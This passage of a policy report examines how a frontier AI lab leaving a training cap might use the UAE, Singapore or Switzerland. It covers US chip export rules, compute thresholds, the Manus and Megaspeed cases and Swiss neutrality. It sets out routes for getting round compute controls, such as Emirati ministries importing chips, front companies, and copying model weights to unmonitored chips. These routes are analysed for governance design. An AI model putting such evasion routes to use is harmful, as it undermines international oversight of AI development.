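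BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre outside the United States if the supplier knows that the site will provide a lot of computing power to companies from China or other arms-embargoed countries. A company counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China.

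The limit is 12 million "aggregate TPP", which is the total processing performance of all the chips that these companies can use. Dividing by the score of one chip gives the number of chips:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

TechCrunch's estimate is nearly the same, at about 750, and The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeats it. A GB300 scores at least 40,000, so 300 of them would be enough to reach the limit. The Diffusion Rule had let companies export more than twice that limit as a low-volume order without a licence, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

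At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second each, 750 H100s would take about 39 days to reach 10²⁴ operations, the cap in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft, and more than 50 years to reach 5 × 10²⁶. BIS's threshold is therefore low enough to cover a fairly small training project. However, it applies only to customers from the restricted countries, so it doesn't affect a data centre that has a gigawatt of chips but no such customers.

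#### Customer checks and linked sites

A supplier must find out whether anyone in an embargoed country directly or indirectly owns or controls the data centre's customers. If the data centre cannot or will not provide this information, the US Bureau of Industry and Security presumes that the supplier knew about a prohibited use. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that suppliers must warn buyers that later renting too much capacity to such customers will require a licence.

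BIS adds up capacity across "linked data centers", which Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes as separate sites connected to operate as a single pool. A Chinese company therefore can't avoid the limit by renting 500 H100s at each of two linked sites.

The rule also applies to chips that are already installed. BIS treats a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as a transfer, which needs a licence even if nobody moves the hardware. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that the owner or operator may then have to apply. Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until about 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule exempts capacity that customers use only for systems that recommend products or content, if the supplier reports it to BIS.

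The control could affect a lab from a country outside the embargoed group. Holland & Knight points out that, according to BIS, the control also covers a customer who trains models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one. A departing lab that rented chips in Abu Dhabi and sold its model to Chinese companies might therefore breach the rule. It could avoid this by turning down Chinese business, most of which it would lose anyway if China had joined the agreement.

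#### Five more countries

The new licence requirement that covers Singapore also applies to Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Brazil. BIS sees a higher risk than usual that chips sent to these five countries will end up elsewhere. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries. The exemption for companies headquartered in the United States applies only if their suppliers submit monthly reports. According to National Law Review, each report must identify the companies involved and their ultimate parents, the product, its processing performance, the quantity and the date.

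BIS also threatened governments in general terms, for the first time in this series of rules. It will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and may respond by restricting their exports to the United States, adding licence requirements for chips, or moving the country to a more restricted country group. A small state that ignored a chip rule could therefore lose US sales of other goods.

#### Designing chips elsewhere

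A lab with enough money might try to design its own AI chips and have them made in Taiwan, instead of buying from Nvidia. BIS now requires a licence before a factory can hand over the most advanced chips, unless the designer is "approved" or "authorized". Designers from most countries outside Taiwan and the friendlier country groups can't become authorized. This would exclude a designer headquartered in Saudi Arabia, but one in Abu Dhabi might qualify because the UAE is now in group A:5. Designing a competitive chip takes years, so this route wouldn't help a lab with twelve months' notice.

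#### Doubts about the law

The law firm WilmerHale questions whether BIS has the power to do all of this. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it authority over cloud access, but the bill has not become law. BIS appears to claim much of that authority anyway in the November rule. The operator of a data centre outside the United States could challenge the rule in an American court, and might win.

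The government also seems to have been divided over the rule. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it and directed BIS to issue it, an unusual statement for an agency to make about its own regulation. BIS is accepting comments until January and could still change the details.

### What the November rule changed for the UAE

The July rule had left a weakness in the licence requirement for the UAE. For the most powerful chips, the UAE was covered by a worldwide requirement that the Diffusion Rule had created. BIS was enforcing that requirement only for certain countries, none of them in A:5, and for companies from embargoed states. When BIS moved the UAE to A:5, it therefore had to declare that it would keep enforcing the requirement there. Baker McKenzie point out that it did so in its explanation of the rule. BIS amended the regulation itself only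 for a less powerful class of chips.

In November BIS abolished the Diffusion Rule, including its worldwide licence requirement, and wrote a licence requirement for the UAE into the regulation. Unlisted Emirati buyers now clearly need a licence, but Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) reports that BIS will presume in favour of approving their applications and that approved entities remain exempt. Washington could withdraw this presumption for a banned lab, but only if it noticed the application.

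The July rule had also done little to stop G42 from renting its licence-free chips to Chinese companies. BIS maintains that its older rules already applied if a Chinese company paid for the chips or used more than half of a site's computing power, but those rules didn't cover smaller customers. The November control does, and it applies even to approved entities because their exemption doesn't override BIS's rules on how customers use the chips.

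The 35,000 GB300s that G42 received approval to buy have a combined score of at least 1.4 billion. If they were all in linked data centres, G42 could rent less than 1 per cent of them to Chinese companies without a licence.

The departing lab could still exploit a gap in both rules. Emirati government agencies can import chips indefinitely without a licence. If a ministry bought 35,000 GB300s and let the lab use them over the network, BIS would probably argue that the lab was an end user and needed its own approval. The lab's lawyers could reply that renting computing power was never an export, and that the November rule changed this only for companies from embargoed countries. The United States could close the gap by rewriting the rule, but the ministry might already have the chips by then.

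### Which terms could serve an agreement

American officials wrote these terms to keep computing power from China and to help American companies sell abroad. Nearly all the terms depend on who the buyer or customer is. An international agreement would require knowing what the customer was training and how much computation it was using, and none of the terms directly measures either.

| Term | Possible use against a banned lab | Main weakness |
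|---|---|---|
| Approved entities | Remove the lab's landlord from the list | Stops only new chips |
| Control on data centre use | Require a licence for training above the cap | BIS may lack the legal power |
| Customer checks | Identify the lab behind a front company | Ownership doesn't reveal what the customer is training |
| Linked-site rule | Stop a lab from splitting a run between sites | Depends on operators reporting the links |
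| Monthly shipment reports | Keep a record of where chips are | Don't cover the UAE |
| American ownership of G42 | Order the landlord to evict the lab | Other members must trust Washington to do so |
| Matching investment | None | Makes Washington more reluctant to punish the UAE |

The control on data centre use is the most promising. It already requires permission for a change in what chips are doing, even years after delivery. If Congress gave BIS clear authority, it could replace the test of a customer's nationality with one based on the size of a training run. Operators would then have to measure how much computing their customers use as well as check who owns those customers. As Heim and colleagues argue, large cloud companies could probably do this with data they already collect.

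Removing a host's exemption would be quicker, but the United States would have to do it before the host had stockpiled chips. American licences can keep a host from reaching the frontier for years, but they are a poor way to enforce a low cap once a modest number of chips has arrived.

In November, BIS removed the Diffusion Rule's control on model weights, although it has restricted individual models by other means. A departing lab could train a model above the cap, copy the weights to several countries and run them on unmonitored chips. An agreement would need a new control to address this.

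The UAE's record is an uncertain guide to how far it would yield to Washington. It gave up Chinese hardware, promised enormous investments, and is considering giving up control of its main AI company, all in exchange for access to better technology. That record doesn't show how it would respond if Washington asked it to turn away a frontier lab.

The terms have also become easier as the UAE has found more to offer. In 2023 it needed a licence for chips, like other countries that worried BIS, but by July 2026 it had joined the group for close allies, partly because of its money and its help against Iran. A host with that much to offer could ask Washington to overlook a lab, particularly if American investors owned part of it.

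China would object to basing a joint agreement on the present American rules. They treat Chinese companies as the threat, while letting eight American companies import unlimited advanced chips into the UAE without a licence. Beijing would have good reason to fear that one of the eight might train above the cap in Abu Dhabi with Washington's quiet consent. It would probably insist on the same checks for OpenAI as for Alibaba, which the American rules don't currently require.

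## Singapore: a business base between two powers

Singapore has much less land and electricity than the Gulf states, so a departing lab would want it mainly as a place to register and to base its researchers. AI companies already use it this way. None is known to have gone there to avoid an AI agreement, so the evidence comes from companies that moved for other reasons, especially the start-up Manus, and from Singapore's response to American chip controls.

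### What attracts AI companies

Singapore is one of the few places that suit American and Chinese companies equally well. Ang (2026), in *Both U.S. and Chinese AI firms are setting up shop in Singapore*, quotes a data company executive whose Chinese, Korean and Japanese AI customers all use Singapore as a hub. The country has stable politics, and its courts apply common law in English.

Chinese start-ups go to Singapore partly to reassure foreign customers that Beijing can't access their intellectual property. American companies go partly to hire foreigners who would struggle to get US visas. Milli Chronicle's *Singapore emerges as neutral AI hub amid intensifying US-China tech rivalry* reports both motives and says Singapore approves some work passes within days. Since 2023, people who earn at least S$30,000 a month have been able to apply for a five-year pass that doesn't tie them to one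 employer and lets their spouses work. The spouses' right to work could attract some researchers who would otherwise stay in California for a partner's career.

Singapore's tax breaks would matter less to a frontier lab than to a start-up. The normal corporate rate is 17 per cent, and a company that develops intellectual property in Singapore can qualify for a rate as low as 5 per cent on the income from it. But since 2025 Singapore has topped up the tax of multinational groups with yearly revenue of at least €750 million to 15 per cent, and Anthropic's revenue is many times that threshold.

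Singapore also has two large state investors: GIC, which invests the government's reserves, and Temasek, a state-owned investment company. In February 2026, GIC and the American firm Coatue led a $30 billion funding round for Anthropic, and Temasek took part. If Anthropic were the departing lab, the host government would already own some of it. However, both investors have large holdings in the United States, which the US government could freeze.

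### Offices without large training runs

OpenAI opened a regional office in Singapore in 2024. In May 2026 it committed S$300 million ($234 million) to the country and announced an applied AI lab, its first outside the United States. Ang reports that the lab will be a base for engineers who work inside customers' organisations and adapt OpenAI's products for them. The commitment would pay for a gigawatt of computing capacity for less than a week.

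Google DeepMind also has an applied AI lab in Singapore. Since late 2025 it has had a team there working on reasoning in Gemini, Google's main model, and this work is closer to frontier research. In June, Anthropic was advertising jobs there in finance, product support and economic research. Milli Chronicle lists Meta's Superintelligence Labs among the companies present. Tencent and other Chinese companies are expanding there too, and Chinese technology companies offer people with AI doctorates $150,000 to $273,000 a year to work in Singapore.

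The departing lab could hire good engineers in Singapore and a few people who have worked on a leading model, but no frontier developer trains its main models there. The government's plans also target smaller companies. Kampong AI, a business park with housing, should open to start-ups in 2028.

### Land and electricity

Singapore covers about 735 square kilometres, and a campus the size of the planned UAE-US one would take up 3.5 per cent of that. The country generates about 95 per cent of its electricity from imported natural gas. It uses roughly 57 TWh of electricity a year, so a gigawatt of chips running all year would add about 15 per cent to demand, compared with 5 per cent in the UAE.

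In 2019 the government stopped approving new data centres because they used so much land and power. It ended the pause in 2022 and has since released capacity in small amounts. In 2023 it split about 80 MW among four bidders, in 2024 it promised at least 300 MW more, and in December 2025 it invited bids for at least 200 MW. It has also set aside land on Jurong Island, an industrial area, for a data centre park of up to 700 MW.

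The lab would need about 500 MW for its research and one large training run a year, which is more than the capacity Singapore released in 2023 and 2024 combined. The Jurong Island park would be big enough, but it is very unlikely to be ready within the lab's twelve months. Singapore's existing data centres have a capacity of about 1.4 GW, but they mostly do ordinary cloud computing and have little free space.

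A strict cap would be easier to break. A thousand H100s could exceed 10²⁴ operations in a month while drawing less than 2 MW, and Singapore could house them in an existing building.

Companies that want data centres near Singapore often build them in Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait, where land and power are cheaper. By 2025 Johor had hundreds of megawatts of capacity running and several gigawatts planned. The departing lab could put its chips there and its researchers in Singapore. But Malaysia would then host the training, so it would also have to stay outside the agreement. Malaysian buyers also need the same American licences as Singaporean ones.

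### Voluntary rules and safety work

Singapore has no general AI law and no limit on the size of a training run. Its Model AI Governance Framework, first published in 2019 and extended to generative AI in 2024, is voluntary guidance. AI Verify, a set of government-backed testing tools, is also voluntary. The binding rules cover narrower matters, such as personal data and faked videos of election candidates. A lab that trained above an international cap would therefore not break any Singaporean AI rule unless the country joined the agreement or passed a new law.

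The government has put more effort into international work on AI safety. It set up a national AI safety institute at Nanyang Technological University in 2024 and hosted the scientific exchange behind the Singapore Consensus. It also worked with Rwanda to publish an AI guide for small states. None of this work has created binding obligations so far. Singapore also didn't help negotiate the Council of Europe's convention. Schwab and colleagues note that none of the eleven non-member states that did was in Southeast Asia.

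### The sale of Manus

Manus is the best-documented case of an AI company moving to Singapore and then being pursued by its old home state. The company makes an AI agent, software that completes tasks such as market research and coding with little supervision. The product ran largely on other companies' models, including Anthropic's Claude, so Manus wasn't a frontier developer and had no huge training runs to move.

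Manus's parent company, Butterfly Effect, started in China. In spring 2025, the American venture capital firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in it. According to China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026), Manus then closed its Chinese offices, laid off employees and moved to Singapore. Butterfly Effect reincorporated there, which allowed it to avoid US restrictions on investment in Chinese AI companies.

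Manus may not have left China completely. IBTimes UK's *How China Stopped Meta's $2B+ Manus AI Deal* cites a *New York Times* report that the company still had development teams in Beijing and Wuhan when Meta bought it. Ang also says Manus kept a presence in China.

Meta announced its purchase of Manus for more than $2 billion at the end of December 2025. Chinese regulators began reviewing the deal in January, and in March the authorities barred two of Manus's co-founders from leaving the country. In April the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, prohibited foreign investment in Manus and ordered the companies to cancel the deal, according to The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*. By then Meta had already completed the purchase and built the technology into some of its products.

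Meta complied anyway, and by June it had cut its operational and data links with Manus, according to *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (Lee, 2026). On 11 August Manus announced that it would be independent again. Users would lose data created since 29 December, which the company blamed on "regulatory requirements in specific parts of the world" (*Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal*, 2026).

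### China's power over a company that has left

Beijing argued that technology developed in China by people working there legally remains under Chinese control, wherever the company later registers. Chinese officials call such moves "Singapore washing", according to IBTimes UK. Sebastian Wiendieck, a lawyer quoted by Ang, said regulators "looked straight through the Singapore holding structure".

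The legal argument would have mattered much less if Beijing had been unable to enforce it. Beijing could restrict the two founders because they were in China at the time. If the *New York Times* report is right, Beijing could also put pressure on the company's staff. It could threaten the buyer too, since Meta got about a tenth of its 2024 revenue from Chinese advertisers. Singapore's government could do very little about any of this, and it doesn't appear to have contested the order.

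China can also stop the people a company needs from leaving the country. The executive quoted by Ang said that researchers at some of his Chinese customers can't go abroad without telling the government, so those companies have to hire locally in Singapore.

Beijing blocked Manus's sale to an American company, but it is not known to have ordered Manus to close or return to China. Someone briefed on the decision told the *Financial Times* that it was mostly a warning against similar deals and a way to gain leverage before a summit with Trump. Manus stayed open, and a lab that wanted to train above a cap would care more about that than about being sold.

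The departing lab in the scenario is American, and the United States doesn't usually stop its citizens from going abroad. It could still charge them with crimes, cancel their passports or arrest them when they came home to visit. Any office left in California would be as exposed as Manus's teams in Wuhan. Investors might also decline to fund the lab, because they might never get their money out if the United States could undo a sale to any buyer that did business in the country.

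### Megaspeed and the chip cases

American officials have worried for years that companies in Singapore help China get restricted chips. In early 2025 a US congressional committee alleged that DeepSeek had obtained them through Singaporean intermediaries. That February, Singapore charged three people with fraud over servers that may have contained Nvidia chips. They had allegedly said the servers' final destination was Malaysia, when the servers may have gone elsewhere. A minister said the case had nothing to do with DeepSeek, but some news reports suggested a link, according to Mondaq's *The United States And Singapore Signal More Robust Export Control Enforcement*.

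Singapore's part in the chip trade is mostly billing. According to CNA's *Singapore does not condone businesses who use local ties*, Nvidia billed about 22 per cent of its revenue to customers in Singapore, but products physically delivered there brought in less than 1 per cent. The government therefore often can't tell where chips go after a Singaporean company buys them.

Megaspeed, a cloud company registered in Singapore, and its affiliates imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025, according to Bloomberg figures in The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist*. Bloomberg called Megaspeed the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. The company grew out of a Chinese gaming business. A reporter who visited its parent company's registered address found an interior design firm there.

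US authorities began investigating in late 2024 whether Megaspeed had diverted chips to China. Singapore's police and customs started their own investigation in February 2025 into possible false declarations about servers. In June 2025 American investigators checked the company's site with Singaporean police, according to IANS's *US curbs exports to Megaspeed, Alibaba unit*, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. The company says it has obeyed American export law.

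The case became a scandal in November 2026, when news reports described a personal relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive. US authorities suspect her of spying for China, which Beijing denies. On 23 November BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List, including Apex, a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba. A source quoted in The Business Times' *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* said Apex had paid Megaspeed and others about $4.2 billion in advance to rent computing capacity. Alibaba says that Apex never diverted restricted chips and that it will challenge the listing.

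About two years passed between the start of the American investigation and the Entity List decision, which is about four times as long as 35,000 GB300s would need for a training run the size of Grok 4's. A front company might therefore keep a banned lab supplied for long enough to finish such a run, although the major powers would presumably put much more effort into finding one than they put into investigating Megaspeed.

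### Licences for Singaporean buyers

The November rule exempts American-owned buyers, which puts local cloud companies at a disadvantage in their own country. The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* describes this as a two-tier system.

BIS decides licence applications for Singapore case by case. According to National Law Review, it considers how well the buyer's country controls exports and cooperates with BIS on enforcement. A Singaporean bank's or university's access to chips could therefore depend partly on its government's conduct. If the government sheltered the departing lab, BIS could refuse every Singapore-owned buyer without writing a new rule.

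The effects can also come quickly. Within two weeks of the announcement, Nvidia reportedly told manufacturers to stop shipping servers to Singapore and three of its neighbours, perhaps only until companies worked out how to comply. Aolani, a Singaporean cloud company, had planned to rent computing power to ByteDance. CNA's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia* reports that bankers have stopped issuing about $500 million of credit for the project.

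Analysts at the credit rating agency Fitch expect Southeast Asian governments to find it harder to keep access to American technology while attracting Chinese investment, according to The Korea Times' *Singapore 'engaging' with local firms over US chip restrictions* (2026). Singapore has built much of its AI business on doing both. An agreement led jointly by the United States and China might make this easier, but not for a government that hosted a lab outside the agreement.

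### The government's replies

Singapore's ministers have tried to satisfy Washington without promising to enforce its rules. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said on 24 November, "We do not enforce America's export controls", but added that companies must not use Singapore to get around them. The Straits Times' *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues* reports that the two governments are working on a way to share information so that the United States can enforce the controls itself.

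Wong also complained that Singapore had not received all the information on Megaspeed that it had requested from the United States. Josephine Teo, the digital minister, said that the American server maker Supermicro had given investigators very little support. She also says in CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions* that the government wants legitimate businesses to keep their access to chips. She spoke to the head of BIS the day after the rule came out, and CNA's *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements* reports that they agreed to work on practical ways to maintain this access.

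Singapore may also tighten its own rules. Deputy Prime Minister Gan Kim Yong said the government was reviewing its regulations and monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore has not confirmed reports of Nvidia shipment halts* (2026). He also said the government needed evidence from other countries before it could act.

The government can remove a foreigner with much less evidence than a prosecution needs. In February 2026 police concluded they couldn't prove Alice Huang had committed an offence over the server declarations. They still gave her a stern warning, and Singapore barred her from returning because the police believed she had misled them about her role. The departing lab's researchers would live in Singapore on passes that the government could cancel just as easily.

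### Host or organiser

Singapore has a reason to want its own frontier lab. In June 2026 the US government temporarily barred non-Americans from using Anthropic's Mythos model, and Ang warns that Singapore could lose access to other leading models in the same way. A lab based there, with GIC as a shareholder, would offer some protection against that. But the lab would still need American chips, and Singapore couldn't supply enough power to keep it at the frontier for long.

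Singapore's government would risk a great deal by sheltering a banned company. Both the United States and China could punish it. About 6,000 American companies operate in Singapore, and its economy depends on foreign trade far more than most. A Gulf state might sell oil to other customers after a quarrel with Washington, but Singapore attracts business mostly through its reputation for reliability, and it would lose much of that reputation.

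On the day he discussed Megaspeed, Wong also called for a stronger global framework so that people "never, ever lose control over these very powerful autonomous systems". He said that no single country, including the United States or China, could decide how to govern AI, and that Singapore would keep bringing governments together to discuss it. This position is easy to take while no agreement exists, but it fits the country's interests, because a small state gets more influence from joining the negotiations, or from hosting the body that tests models, than from hosting a lab that both superpowers want to close.

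Singapore's cooperation would probably depend on how the agreement came about. Singapore says it has no legal duty to enforce another country's unilateral export controls, but its law on strategic goods follows multilateral controls, including those set by the UN Security Council. If the Security Council backed a cap on training, Singapore would very likely enforce it, but if Washington and Beijing announced a cap between themselves, Singapore might resent having had no say and take longer to pass a law.

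Even then, Singapore would probably refuse to give the lab a legal seat. It would be less likely to notice researchers who arrived one at a time to work for an ordinary-looking software company, or a trading company that bought chips for a data centre abroad. Megaspeed did business from Singapore for nearly two years before Singapore's police began to investigate it.

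## Switzerland: researchers, neutrality and the end of banking secrecy

Switzerland attracts AI researchers much as Singapore does, and more of those in Switzerland already work on designing new models. Swiss banks also hid foreigners' money from their home governments for decades. The departing lab might therefore ask Bern for a legal seat and homes for its staff, and look elsewhere for most of its chips. No lab is known to have made such a request. The best guides to how Bern would respond are the offices that AI companies already have in Zurich and the end of banking secrecy, which the United States forced on Swiss banks.

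### Researchers in Zurich

Switzerland has two leading technical universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL in Lausanne, and AI companies have opened offices near both to hire from them. Google employs about 5,000 people in Zurich, and Anthropic has a research office there. Some of Google's Zurich researchers helped invent the vision transformer, a widely used design for models that interpret images. OpenAI opened a Zurich office in December 2024 by hiring three of the inventors from Google DeepMind. All three left for Meta about half a year later, so a lab that moved to Zurich would have to keep outbidding nearby companies.

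A lab with a Zurich office would already have a lease, a payroll and some senior staff there. If the US ordered its citizens to stop working for the lab, the order wouldn't bind a German engineer in Zurich, although Germany could issue its own order if it had joined the agreement.

### Alps and Apertus

The country's largest AI machine is Alps, a public supercomputer in Lugano with 10,752 Nvidia GH200 chips, each about as fast as an H100 in training. If a lab had all of Alps and got 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second from each chip, it would pass 10²⁴ operations in under three days. A training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, roughly the size of Grok 4's, would take 3.7 years. Scientists and the national weather service already share the machine.

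In September 2025 ETH Zurich, EPFL and the supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open model that they had trained on Alps. The larger version has 70 billion parameters and learned from 15 trillion tokens, so its training took about

6 × 7 × 10¹⁰ × 1.5 × 10¹³ ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

That is about one-eightieth of Grok 4's total, but more than six times the limit in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft. Switzerland therefore has the same reason as the UAE to dislike a very strict cap.

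Netzwoche's *Nationalrat will eine souveräne Schweizer KI-Infrastruktur* (2026) reports that in March 2026 both chambers of parliament backed a motion for a sovereign AI infrastructure over the government's opposition. The vote shows that Swiss politicians worry about depending on foreign AI, but the motion calls for the state to build infrastructure with partners, which is very different from sheltering an American company. Swiss IT Magazine's *Bund zeigt Zwischenstand der KI-Regulierung* (2026) reports that the federal administration had only two million francs for developing its AI strategy measures and dropped two of them for lack of funds.

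### Power, permits and capital

Switzerland uses about 57 TWh of electricity a year, almost the same as Singapore, so a gigawatt of chips would raise demand by the same 15 per cent. Gösgen, one of the country's two large nuclear reactors, produces about a gigawatt. Hydropower supplies more than half of Swiss electricity, but it falls in winter, when the country often relies on imports. New high-voltage lines take around 15 years to plan and build, and local objections can also delay a large building for years.

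The winter electricity imports come from EU countries. In March 2026 the government sent Parliament a package of EU treaties that includes an electricity agreement, according to blue News' *Federal Council hands over "Bilaterals III" EU treaty package to Parliament* (2026). Opponents can force a referendum on it. If the EU had joined the AI agreement, it could make electricity cooperation harder for a Swiss government that hosted the lab.

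A few dozen megawatts would be much easier to find, since Zurich has many commercial data centres, but that much power would be enough to exceed only a strict cap.

Immigration rules would slow the lab's move without preventing it. EU citizens can generally work in Switzerland without a quota. For 2026 the government allowed 8,500 permits for skilled workers from most other countries, 4,500 of them long-term. If the lab brought 500 Americans, they would need 11 per cent of the country's long-term permits. Employers usually also have to show that they couldn't find a suitable person in Switzerland or the EU, which should be easy when they are hiring someone who has trained a frontier model.

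Capital is harder to assess. Swiss banks manage more than $2 trillion for foreigners, but that money belongs to their customers, who mostly want to keep it safe. Swiss start-ups raised about 2.4 billion francs of venture capital in 2024, which would pay for a gigawatt of computing for less than three months. The country has no sovereign fund that could cover the lab's losses on the government's orders, as Abu Dhabi's could, so the lab would need private investors willing to anger the US government.

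### Slow laws and fast emergencies

The Federal Council, Switzerland's government, chose its approach to AI law on 12 February 2025. Its *AI regulation* (2025) announced that Switzerland would ratify the Council of Europe's AI convention and continue to regulate AI in particular sectors, such as healthcare and transport. *Artificial intelligence*, a summary by the federal communications office (BAKOM), says that general rules will cover only key areas that affect fundamental rights, such as data protection.

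Switzerland signed the convention in March 2025. According to *Rechtliche Aspekte von KI*, an article from the Bern University of Applied Sciences, the convention applies mainly to public bodies. It would therefore have little effect on a private lab training a model in Zurich.

The bill to carry out the convention is late. The Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Regulation of AI* gives the end of 2026 as the deadline for opening a consultation, in which cantons, parties and interest groups comment on a draft. In October the government said the consultation would open in spring 2027, according to Swiss IT Magazine. The government also published a toolkit to help industries write voluntary codes. After the consultation, Parliament still has to debate the bill, and citizens can force a referendum by collecting 50,000 signatures in 100 days. Switzerland will therefore probably not ratify the convention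 before 2028, three years after signing it.

A treaty that capped AI training would probably go through the same steps. Switzerland could support the treaty from the first day and still take three years to join, because its legislature is slow. The departing lab would need about six months to train a model the size of Grok 4 on 35,000 GB300s, if it could get the chips.

But the government can act much faster in an emergency. In March 2023 it used emergency powers to arrange UBS's takeover of Credit Suisse over a weekend. The financial regulator ordered Credit Suisse to write bonds worth about 16 billion francs down to zero. A federal court ruled that the order was unlawful in October 2025, two and a half years later. A lab attracted by stable Swiss law could face a similar wait if it challenged an emergency order.

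### The Geneva summit

Since 2023 governments have held a series of international summits on AI, which are the world's main meetings on the subject. Papers released by BAKOM (2026) record that Albert Rösti, the Swiss minister responsible for communications, expressed interest in hosting one, first at Bletchley Park in England, where the series began, and again in Paris. Geneva will host the next summit on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026). The UAE, which like Switzerland is one of the four possible hosts for the departing lab, will hold the following summit in 2028, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026).

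The government's preparations for the 2027 AI summit in Geneva are modest. It expects to spend about six million francs and has appointed Fabiola Gianotti, former head of the CERN physics laboratory, as its delegate, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit*. Heads of state and government will not meet at the summit, which keeps the cost down (Blick's *Genève recevra le plus grand sommet mondial sur l'IA en 2027*). Their absence would also make it hard to agree on a serious limit to AI training.

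Rösti said in July that international governance of AI is welcome if it is "minimal" (Swissinfo, *Switzerland against global over-regulation of AI, says minister*, 2026). Members of Parliament from every parliamentary group have since pushed for more. They want the summit to focus on global risks, according to Schurter's *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung* (2026).

The government answered two of their demands in November. It rejected a motion to use the summit to start work on a binding treaty against severe AI risks, though Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026) reports that it partly shared the concern. It then accepted motions asking it to seek international minimum standards for the extreme risks of the most capable models and to support independent testing and verification. cash.ch's *Bundesrat nimmt Forderung nach Führung bei KI-Sicherheit an*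 reports that the government gave no reasons and that the National Council, the lower house, still had to vote.

The Green politician Gerhard Andrey, who wrote one of the accepted motions, wants Geneva to become for AI what Basel is for banking, the place where governments negotiate rules for the largest risks. In Inside IT's *Parldigi direkt*, he also proposes a Swiss testing body whose findings other countries would trust, and a shared research laboratory to which Switzerland would contribute Alps and Apertus. Andrey has an interest in presenting the government as won over to his view. Still, hosting a lab outside the agreement would put his plan at risk, because few governments would trust Switzerland to verify a cap while a company in Zurich was breaking it.

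Switzerland's reluctance about a binding treaty makes it more likely to join late or ask for weaker terms. That reluctance is much weaker evidence that Switzerland would shelter a lab from a treaty other countries had already signed.

### What neutrality covers

In law, neutrality concerns wars between states, though a lab's managers might hope that Swiss neutrality would protect them. The main written rules are in the Hague Conventions of 1907. A neutral state must stay out of the fighting, must not supply either side with weapons or troops, and must not let either side use its territory. The warring states must respect that territory in return. Because Switzerland is permanently neutral, it must also avoid peacetime commitments that would draw it into a war, such as membership of a military alliance.

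None of these rules concerns a company in a dispute with its home government over a limit on training, so Switzerland would have no duty to take the lab in. The conventions cover soldiers who flee into a neutral country, but require that country to detain them. Neutrality also wouldn't stop Switzerland from joining an AI agreement. The country has belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty since 1977.

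Neutrality also does not oblige anyone to sell chips to Switzerland. American export controls apply whether or not the buyer is neutral. Switzerland has accepted such controls before. In 1951, under American pressure, it informally agreed to limit its exports of strategic goods to the Soviet bloc, and it remained neutral throughout the Cold War. In February 2022, it adopted the EU's sanctions against Russia within days of the invasion of Ukraine.

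Neutrality might still affect domestic politics. If the agreement looked like an American-Chinese deal imposed on everyone else, Swiss politicians could cite neutrality as a reason to stay out of it. That would be a choice, and other governments could punish Switzerland for it.

### A chip quota and a 39 per cent tariff

In January 2025 the Biden administration left Switzerland out of the 18 favoured allies in its AI Diffusion Rule. Switzerland would have had a national quota of 790 million TPP until the end of 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. A lab using the entire quota for one training run would have needed about 290 days to reach 5 × 10²⁶ operations.

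Neutrality doesn't explain the decision, because neutral Ireland was on the favoured list and Poland, a NATO member, was not. The quotas never took effect, but for four months Swiss universities and cloud companies had to plan for a chip shortage that their country had done nothing to provoke.

Switzerland is now better placed than the other three possible hosts because the licence requirements for the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Singapore don't apply to it. An ordinary Swiss company can still import advanced chips without US permission, and the departing lab could buy its first chips this way. The US would presumably respond by putting the lab on the Entity List or by extending the licence requirements to Switzerland, as it did to Singapore within three days.

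The tariffs of 2025 did more damage. In April President Trump announced a 31 per cent tariff on Swiss goods, and in August he raised it to 39 per cent, while competitors in the EU paid 15. He objected to Switzerland's trade surplus with the United States, and the Swiss had little left to offer because they had already abolished their own tariffs on industrial goods. On 14 November the two governments announced that the tariff would fall to 15 per cent and that Swiss companies would invest $200 billion in the United States by the end of 2028, about a fifth of Switzerland's annual output.

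The 39 per cent tariff lasted about three months. Switzerland found no effective way to retaliate and got out of it by offering investment, much as the UAE did to get chips. The US Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 that the emergency law behind these tariffs didn't authorise them, so a president would now need another legal basis to impose similar tariffs over a lab. But this dispute was only about trade, and a government that was also breaking up an international agreement could expect less sympathy from its neighbours.

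### How the United States ended banking secrecy

Since 1934 Swiss law has made it a crime for bankers to reveal their customers' affairs. Swiss authorities helped foreign investigators in cases of tax fraud, such as forging documents, but didn't treat failing to declare money as a crime. A foreigner could therefore hide savings in Zurich with little risk. In March 2008 the finance minister, Hans-Rudolf Merz, told foreign critics that they would break their teeth on banking secrecy.

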